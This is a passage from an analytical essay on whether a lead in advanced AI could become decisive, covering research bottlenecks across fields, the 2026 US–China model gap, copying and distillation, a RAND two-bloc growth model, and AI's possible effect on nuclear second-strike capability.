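An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Economists would say the marginal return to pilots, the extra output from one more, is low. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei applies the same idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter would help with a particular task and how soon. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The AI has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people which experiments to run.

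Amodei lists five things that could limit such an AI. Some processes in the outside world, such as cell growth, do not speed up when the researcher is more intelligent. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and habits restrict what people can do, and the laws of physics set further limits. He expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, and less over time as it finds ways around them.

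A simple formula shows where the gains could come from. If a project needs *n* rounds of work, each with *d* weeks of thinking and then *e* weeks of experiments, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people do, the project takes

T = n · (d/s + e)

Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with five weeks of thinking and five weeks of experiments. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

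| Change | Weeks needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None (human researchers) | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking is 100 times as fast | 50.5 | 2 |
| Better predictions cut the rounds from ten to three | 15.2 | 6.6 |
| Each experiment takes half as long | 7.7 | 13 |

Faster thinking alone can at most halve the time research takes. Any further gain depends on how well the AI predicts results and how quickly the equipment produces them.

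The fields below are listed roughly in order of how far they could advance without new physical capacity, starting with the furthest. The times are approximate. Chipmaking comes last even though a clinical trial takes longer, because many hospitals can run a trial but very few factories can make advanced chips.

| Field | How researchers test an idea | Time for one test | What limits progress |
|---|---|---|---|
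| Mathematics | A computer checks the proof | Hours to days | Reasoning |
| Software and AI research | They run the program or train the model | Seconds to months | Chips |
| Chemistry and materials | They make a sample and measure it | Days to weeks | Instruments |
| Medicine | They try the treatment on animals, then people | Months to years | Trials and biological time |
| Chipmaking | They send silicon wafers through a factory | Months | Equipment and practical skill |

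### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 groups of open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, so roughly one attempt in eleven led to something worth releasing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Even if that average excludes failed attempts, and each of those also used three hours, a result would have taken only about 32 hours.

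Checking OpenAI's mathematical results has taken longer than producing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the three contained errors. About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he adds that OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt is unverified until outsiders can repeat it with the model.

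Even a Lean proof needs some human checking. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but not the one the paper describes.

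The best-checked result came from a rival, Anthropic, whose mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean code, on 20 November. Two Lean organisations certified it the next day, after independent tools had confirmed that the code proved the actual hypothesis and not an easier statement (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, and nobody yet fully understands the proof.

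These results still relied on more than clever software. The Navier–Stokes solution reportedly took a swarm of agents and millions of dollars of computing. Lean users checked the Riemann proof against a library of definitions they had spent years building. Human ideas mattered too. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier batch from OpenAI's model Astra used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. But nobody needed a laboratory, so mathematics is good evidence that AI can transform a field with computers alone.

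The October results are weaker evidence that such advances make anyone powerful. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of them. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers constantly use to split signals into frequencies. It replaces a factor of log *n* in the running time with log *n* to the power 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that change alone would save less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson does expect practical uses once people understand the ideas, and he points out that AI could also help by understanding and applying them itself. Codebreaking is an exception, since a mathematical advance there could be useful almost at once.

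A proof also can't show how nature behaves. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is consistent enough to "exist". Most physicists had already assumed this because the theory's predictions match experiments. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the rules of the prize for this problem exclude. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that a further claim, to have completed the Standard Model of particle physics, concerns a theory with no Higgs field. Experimenters found that field's particle in 2012. Amodei argues more generally that physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

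It is also unclear how far skill in mathematics carries over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### AI research and the supply of chips

AI research, like mathematics, happens on computers. But testing a new way to train models usually means training one, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. So the number of chips available could limit progress even if ideas were plentiful.

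*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that the answer depends on whether doubling the research effort on a company's algorithms, with the same chips, makes the algorithms at least twice as good. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can double the quality again, and progress sustains itself until it meets some other limit.

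To make the test more exact, let *r* be the number of times quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce of AI researchers has also doubled, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Value of r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
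|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research allow for a value below 1, but there is a good chance that it is higher. These estimates probably overstate what the AI researchers could achieve without new chips. The leading companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year, so part of the past progress came from experiments on new chips rather than extra thinking. If doubling the number of researchers without new chips raises the effective research effort by only 41% (a factor of the square root of 2), every doubling in the bottom row takes 12 months and progress does not speed up.

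The AI researchers would also use chips that their experiments need. But with better algorithms, many experiments need less computing power, and a good researcher learns more from each one. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which effect is larger.

In March 2025 Davidson tried to allow for both the feedback and the limits, and estimated that AI research by AI would most likely fit three years of progress, and perhaps as many as ten, into one year. 80,000 Hours illustrates the effect of three years' progress by starting with 10 million AI workers. The number of models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year, so the workforce would grow about 27-fold, to 270 million, and the models would also be smarter. Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but with less effect than many people imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish.

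There is little independent evidence on how much AI speeds up this research now. The article from 80,000 Hours estimates that it raises researchers' productivity by 3 to 30%. That range looks dated because, according to Binder, researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But writing code is only part of the job. If it took half of a researcher's time and now takes none, the researcher can be twice as productive, but only with enough chips to test twice as many ideas. Sarma and colleagues consider the speed-up the most important indicator to watch for rapid gains in capability. They say the companies are best placed to measure it but may be reluctant to publish their figures unless their competitors do.

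### Chemistry, biology and medicine

Chemists and biologists have to make something and then test what it does. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an enzyme system that Claude had helped discover. A group in Copenhagen had already worked on the system for four years, so the announcement suggests that AI can get more out of work a laboratory has already done, but it is poor evidence of what AI could find without a laboratory. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which scientists who used AI published about 30% more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who didn't, though a count of papers is a weak measure of discovery.

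Amodei, who used to do research in biology, is much more optimistic. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. His examples include gene editing with CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent matters more than luck or long searches. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, so that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

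CRISPR is a less clear case than he suggests. In 2005 several teams noticed that parts of these bacterial sequences matched the DNA of viruses, which revealed what the sequences were for. They found the match by searching genome databases, which barely existed in the 1980s. A cleverer biologist might have saved some of the 25 years, but part of the delay was due to a lack of data.

If every discovery took as much laboratory work as today, making ten times as many would require ten times the laboratories. Running equipment day and night instead of 40 hours a week would allow about four times as much work. Each experiment would then have to be 2.4 times as useful to reach a tenfold increase, which doesn't seem absurd for a very good AI. But longer running hours help only where the staff's working hours are the limit, and not with processes that already continue overnight, such as growing bacteria.

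Amodei accepts that some delays can't be shortened. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the average pace could be the same. This is because some experiments have to follow each other. If a series of experiments takes three years, none will be finished after one year, even with thousands running in parallel, but a decade is long enough to complete three in a row.

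Design can be a small part of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and the American regulator authorised it in December. A designer with unlimited intelligence would have saved those two days but still had to wait for nearly all of the other eleven months.

Amodei thinks that trials could be much shorter, and that the COVID vaccines should perhaps have been approved after about two months. He attributes some of the delay to bureaucracy, but more of it to drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. This argument is good for drugs that work quickly, but weaker for treatments against ageing, whose results might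 take decades to appear, and for rare side effects, which appear only when many people take a drug.

### Can AI avoid most of the experiments?

Optimists reply that AI will need fewer experiments because it can simulate many of them and choose the rest better, which reduces *n* in the formula. They add that AI can leave robots to carry out the remaining experiments, which reduces *e*.

Simulation has worked well where researchers have enough data. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has made many slow laboratory measurements unnecessary. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. The United States also relies on simulations, along with laboratory work, to keep its nuclear arsenal reliable. It has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but it can check its simulations against more than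 1,000 earlier tests. A newcomer would have the same equations but no test records to check the results against. Better simulation could therefore favour whoever already has the most data, unless the AI can steal the data or calculate the answer from basic physics.

Automated laboratories are harder to judge. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists who reanalysed its measurements concluded that none of the compounds was a new material. The robots had worked quickly, but the software had misidentified what they made. A better AI might well fix that mistake, which would make the robots' speed more useful.

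Many experiments still have to be done by hand, and AI advice may not be enough to give people the skill to do them. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the series, compared with about five without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The models also dated from mid-2025, and an AGI would be more likely to direct trained technicians than beginners. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that anyone with perfect instructions can carry them out.

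The leader would not need to own the laboratories, because commercial ones already run experiments for paying customers and Amodei's AI could send them orders like any other client. That would be enough for much of chemistry and biology in peacetime. But outsourcing would be a poor way to develop a secret weapon, and a foreign government could cut off access to the laboratories at any time.

### Chipmaking

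A chipmaker that wants to improve its manufacturing process has to send wafers through hundreds of steps, which takes about three months for an advanced chip. It can complete about four full rounds a year, one after another, although it can test single steps more often and run several variants at once. Each round also takes up space that could be used to make chips for sale, in a factory that costs billions of dollars.

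Much of the skill in chipmaking is practical. When the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it brought in hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan, even though it owned all the manuals. An AI could learn a lot from the sensors on the machines, but only if their owner gave it access, and the companies with the best data guard it closely.

Past research on chips produced very large gains for the effort invested. According to 80,000 Hours, the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold between 1971 and 2011, while investment in semiconductors rose only 18-fold. However, that increase took twenty doublings over forty years, with new machines for each generation of chips. We can't tell from that history what a thousand times more thinking would achieve in a single year with existing machines.

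AI can design better chips for those machines to print. It can also make software that needs fewer chips, which is quicker because nobody has to build anything. A leader whose AI research had run short of chips would therefore look for software savings first, while any new factory it ordered would take years to start producing.

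## How long a lead lasts, and when it grows

The leader gains less from a factory that takes years to build if its rivals catch up before the factory opens. In 2026 the best American AI models were usually less than a year ahead of the best Chinese ones, and only two months ahead by some comparisons.

### The lead in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out more than eight months apart, so the lag depends a good deal on how one converts points into time. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model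 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but their margins of error overlap.

The gap between countries has been larger. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025. It compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with older closed models. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model from February. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a Claude model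 from November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI trusts the second result less because it has few simulations of this kind and can't tell whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. A real attacker would need both hacking skill and the ability to follow a long plan, though. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking, but about six months behind overall.

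A small gap on general tests can hide a large one in a particular skill. In July, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came third in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% on British and American hacking tests that month, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

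Those who measure the gap may also have an interest in the result. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, put its V4 model three to six months behind the best models. CAISI put the Pro version about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap.

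Later figures are mixed. In October analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model only 3% behind the best American one on LiveBench, a set of tests, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But the gap between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 doesn't show how long the Chinese developer would need to close it. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It said the lag might grow to nine months because the American government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

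The engineer Sebastian Raschka found a much shorter lag. He uses one fixed version of an index so changes to the tests can't distort the comparison. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old, according to Gigazine, and most of the open-weight models he tracks were two to six months behind when they were released.

A reasonable estimate of the lead for most of 2026 is four to seven months, with no clear trend. But all these comparisons start from the day a company releases a model. A leading company can use its best model internally for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with the model that produced its mathematical results, so the real lead may be longer.

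The follower also needs enough chips to run its models. In September Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that China's open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That figure is for models running in large data centres, and Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top model, a gap of more than four months.

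Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Whether a half-year lead is enough depends partly on whether it will grow. So far it hasn't grown much. American companies have far more resources than Chinese ones but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities" (Interconnects, *GLM-5.3*).

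### How rivals copy

Followers keep up partly through their own research and partly by copying. They can most easily copy what the leader publishes or sells. Even if a product reveals nothing about how it works, competitors learn from it that the idea is worth pursuing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, 130 days later. Davidson thinks public releases like o1-preview spread more AI technology than spies do.

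A company can also use a method called distillation, in which it sends a better model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress came from distillation. American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to imitate. But they can't shut out every copier, because they earn their money by answering strangers' questions. A company that kept its best model to itself would be safe from distillation but would need another way to fund its research.

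Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed, which companies seldom publish. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Such moves are one reason the leading firm keeps changing.

Finally, a rival can steal the model. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so a copy would fit on an ordinary hard disk. Anyone who stole a closed model of that size would still need dozens of AI chips to run it, and thousands to use it across an economy.

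Physical technology can be much harder to copy. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy over the past century. As weapons grew more complex, making them came to depend on experience that engineers build up over years and can't fully write down. Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship within three years. The American F-22 fighter entered service in 2005. China had cyber-espionage and access to foreign technology, but its answer, the J-20, entered service only in 2017, with Russian engines.

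An AI model is much easier to copy than a fighter jet. Someone who steals the plans of a jet engine still has to learn how to make the turbine blades, whereas a stolen model works as well as the original on the same chips. Training the next model takes more skill than copying one, and the machines that make advanced chips are at least as hard to copy as jet engines. A follower might therefore get the leader's AI quickly but take years to match the factories and weapons the AI designed. However, AGI might supply some of the experience that China's engine makers lacked, in which case the Gillis' argument would apply mainly to followers without AGI.

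### Would an automated laboratory leak less?

Davidson expects copying to hold back any country that tries to outgrow the rest of the world. Kokotajlo disagreed in a reply, drawing on his earlier argument that faster research would not by itself make spies faster. If the leader's AI did research 100 times as fast as today and a rival took a year to copy a product, the leader would have made a century of progress at today's pace by then.

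He also expected fewer secrets to get out. In an automated laboratory no human would know the important ideas, so nobody could sell them or take them to a new employer, and a spy couldn't learn them by getting hired. Kokotajlo thought it would be easy to stop the AIs doing the research from leaking, and that a leader with better AI would become much harder to hack.

Davidson asked why AI should speed up copying less than inventing, since the copier would also have AI, plus a finished product to study. Kokotajlo, however, was thinking of German engineers with no advanced AI of their own. He agreed that if other countries had equally good AI, copying might also become almost 100 times as fast. Davidson accepted that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. A follower might then be too slow at copying even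 with good AI.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expects the rapid progress in AI software to run out eventually. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and if factories took years to multiply, followers would have time to catch up in industry. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so that by the time the follower has comparable AI, the leader already has more than half of the world's useful factories and machines. Davidson replied that he was unsure whether industry could double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. He and Binder both estimate a doubling time closer to a year. At that pace, the leader's industry would grow by only about 40% during a six-month lead.

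A short lead also gives suppliers some bargaining power. Davidson pointed out that a company with a monopoly on a vital machine could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader would get round this, perhaps by hacking the company or paying its suppliers to switch sides.

Kokotajlo is probably right that a laboratory without people would leak less, but it would also be easier to steal. A competitor would have to hire hundreds of researchers to copy a human laboratory, while it could get an AI laboratory's entire staff by copying one file. His argument also assumes that the AI researchers are loyal to their owner.

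### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma's model of two competing blocs includes both copying and the ways a lead can reinforce itself. Its main variables are the gaps between the leader and the follower in AI technology (*T*), AI use (*U*) and hardware (*H*). The leader begins with a temporary head start in all three, and Sytsma examines whether the gaps then close or keep widening.

The gaps are in logarithms, so 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. Once the head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

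change in T = p·U − a·T

change in U = q·T − b·U

change in H = m·Y − c·H

where *Y* is the gap in income. The letters *a*, *b* and *c* are the speeds at which the gaps close by themselves, through copying for example. If *a* is 0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The other letters work in the leader's favour. Using AI widely generates data and experience that improve it (*p*), better AI gets used more (*q*), and a richer bloc can buy more hardware (*m*).

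Take the first two equations. The technology gap widens if U/T is greater than a/p, and the gap in use widens if U/T is less than q/b. Both can be true at once only if a/p is less than q/b, which is the same as

p·q > a·b

So the lead grows if the loop between use and improvement is stronger than the forces that close the two gaps.

When hardware is scarce, *H* replaces *U* in the first equation, because nobody learns anything from AI that isn't running. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is T + H, and the hardware equation becomes

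change in H = m·T − (c − m)·H

By the same reasoning, the lead now grows if

p·m > a·(c − m)

This loop is slower because it depends on income. Better AI raises income, which pays for more hardware, and the hardware allows more use. A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the follower is too poor to buy as much hardware.

In two of Sytsma's four illustrative sets of numbers, the "development flywheel" and the "stable gap", all three gaps tend to close by themselves, and the technology isn't self-reinforcing.

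| | Flywheel | Stable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which each gap closes by itself (a, b, c) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Learning from use (p) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Better AI gets used more (q) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Income buys hardware (m) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ample hardware: p·q against a·b | 0.81 > 0.04, widens | 0.08 > 0.0225, widens |
| Scarce hardware: p·m against a·(c − m) | 0.09 > 0.02, widens | 0.01 < 0.015, closes |

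In the flywheel example, the lead grows whether or not hardware is scarce. In the other example, the lead would grow if the leader had all the hardware it wanted, but a shortage makes it shrink. Hardware becomes scarce in both, because the leader's use of AI grows faster than its stock of hardware.

How fast the gaps change matters as much as whether they grow or shrink. Solving the equations shows that with ample hardware, the flywheel's gaps eventually double every year. The gaps are measured as logarithms, so each doubling squares the leader's advantage, from twofold to fourfold and then to sixteenfold. Scarce hardware slows this to one doubling every four and a half years. When hardware is scarce, the "stable gap" does close, but it takes about 32 years to halve, so a fourfold lead would still be twofold after that time.

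These numbers can't be observed directly in real economies. The steady lag of Chinese models is weak evidence that the loops have not been much stronger than copying so far, since the United States has had more money and chips throughout. If the lag did grow in late 2026, the cause may have been new restrictions on chips and distillation rather than the leader's own momentum. Neither observation helps much to predict what would happen once AI did most AI research, because *a* could then become negative. If it did, the technology gap would widen on its own, and the lead would grow even if nobody learned anything from using AI.

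### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The head start ranged from three months to two years, investment responded either quickly or slowly, and the other inputs came from wide ranges. The table averages the results over all these cases.

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The gaps close | 21% |
| The gaps widen, but the leader's income is less than 100 times the follower's after 20 years | 28% |
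| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

Every run in the bottom two rows counts as a decisive economic advantage, because the definition depends on whether the gap keeps widening, not on its size. But in the middle row the leader is only about 30% richer on average after two decades, which few people would call decisive.

A longer head start tends to make the gaps larger but hardly affects whether they close, which happens in 20 to 24% of runs in every case. With quick investment, the share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap rises from 46% for a three-month head start to 62% for a two-year one.

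Self-reinforcing technology is present in 96% of the 100-fold gaps, or 1,942 out of 2,024. Of the other 82, the loop through income and hardware produced 80 and the flywheel with ample hardware only two. Where technology reinforced itself, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to appear, and the others took longer. (In these runs the follower does nothing special to stop the leader. Sytsma tests such efforts separately.)

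The 51% figure depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it is not the probability that AGI would make one bloc 100 times as rich as another. Sytsma drew each uncertain number from a range in which every value was equally likely. For technology, the range runs from a gap that closes at a speed of 0.30 to one that reinforces itself at a speed of 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is self-reinforcing, so in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, a lead in technology makes itself larger by assumption.

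About 78% of those 2,500 runs reach a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only about 5% do, and in more than half of them the gap closes. Combining these figures, someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a one-in-ten chance would get a 13% chance of a 100-fold gap instead of 51%. That result would still depend on the ranges chosen for the other inputs. For example, nobody has data on how much AI learns from being used, so Sytsma lets that number be anything from zero to one.

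The upper end of the range for technology is also debatable. AI software has been improving as fast as if the available computing power doubled every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding 4.2. If half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy, and a quarter of that (little more than a guess) remains with the leader after copying, the result is 4.2 × ½ × ¼, or 0.525, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

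This calculation assumes that only the leader ever automates AI research. If the follower did so six months later, the leader would have gained half a year of extra growth at 0.525, making its technology about 30% better. Automation would then stop widening the gap, unless the research itself kept accelerating. The calculation also treats the figure as the amount by which the gap grows in a year, whereas Sytsma's model multiplies it by the size of the gap. Once the leader is more than about 2.7 times ahead, the gap therefore grows faster than the calculation implies, and its growth keeps accelerating. The model sets no upper limit on the gap, though Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would end up very large but finite.

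### What perfect substitution leaves out

The model's most important assumption is that AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour, which rules out the weak links that Jones and others think would slow growth.

Sytsma also gives a formula for AI that replaces people imperfectly. Under this formula, the gain from adding AI depends heavily on how easily it can substitute for people. Suppose AI does 100 times as much work as people do. If the two are perfect substitutes, 10% more AI adds almost 10% to the total labour available. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the same increase adds about 0.1%, because the economy has plenty of what AI can do and is short of everything else. In that case, a leader could use far more AI than its rival and gain almost nothing from it.

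The lead could still grow through better technology, which is partly why Sytsma finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible without perfect substitution. In the model, better technology makes every worker, human or machine, more productive, and there is no limit to the gains. That may be a fair approximation for office work, but making a nurse much more productive would require much better equipment or medicines, which the leader would first have to develop, test and manufacture.

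The model also simplifies the physical economy. Both blocs produce a single good with the same kind of technology, so a shortage of turbine blades or chipmaking machines can't hold up the rest of the economy unless it counts as a shortage of AI hardware. Sytsma also leaves out alliances, the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI, and the use of force. Even the fastest kind of divergence takes about ten years on average to make the leader 100 times as rich, and either side could attack long before then.

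## Whether military or cyber power could decide the matter without a larger economy

A leader that could disarm its rival, or frighten it into giving up, would not have to wait ten years for its economy to far outgrow the rival's. It would need only enough resources for the attack itself. But the two most likely rivals, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so the leader would first have to neutralize the other's arsenal.

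### Why nuclear weapons matter so much

A state has a *second-strike capability* if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to devastate the attacker in return. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome this capability, and claims the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). The political scientist James Fearon thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to do this. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

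Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with the stronger military. North Korea is the usual example. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet still can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do.

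If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would limit the leader's power over a follower even if the leader had an industrial explosion as well as better software. Many countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, and would not have this protection.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, list three ways to remove a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all the weapons, cut the communications that leaders need to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

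### Finding and destroying hidden weapons

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker already knows where they are. Submarines and missiles on lorries are much harder to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a leader in AI might find submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes spot the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Laser satellites could detect even a stationary one, down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines that the satellites found. All this takes a lot of hardware. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation until 2028, and Winter-Levy thinks that detecting submarines throughout even part of the ocean would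 take an enormous number of drones.

Mobile launchers are an easier target for a country that leads in AI and has good software but little new hardware. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. An AI that examined them all could greatly reduce the area the attacker had to search and bombard. The rival might not notice this analysis, since the attacker would not have to build or launch anything to do it.

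The attacker would still have to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has an equal and independent chance of destroying each launcher. The last column adds a missile defence that stops nine out of ten surviving missiles.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead lands, with missile defence |
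|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

In practice the failures would be linked, because a decoy that fools the attacker's software once will probably fool it many times. Complete success would be more likely than in the table, but so would a disaster. The attacker couldn't find out in advance which to expect, because nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's entire arsenal. A single missed submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

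Some strategists don't think the strike has to be perfect. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing debate about "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On this view, a state that could destroy most of its rival's weapons could make more believable threats. That is an advantage, but a government would have to be desperate to carry out the strike if it expected to lose two cities.

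The rival would respond too, and some responses are cheap, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoy lorries, or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon mentions the idea of keeping missile submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where an enemy navy couldn't hunt them. Larger changes are slow. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

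### Missile defence

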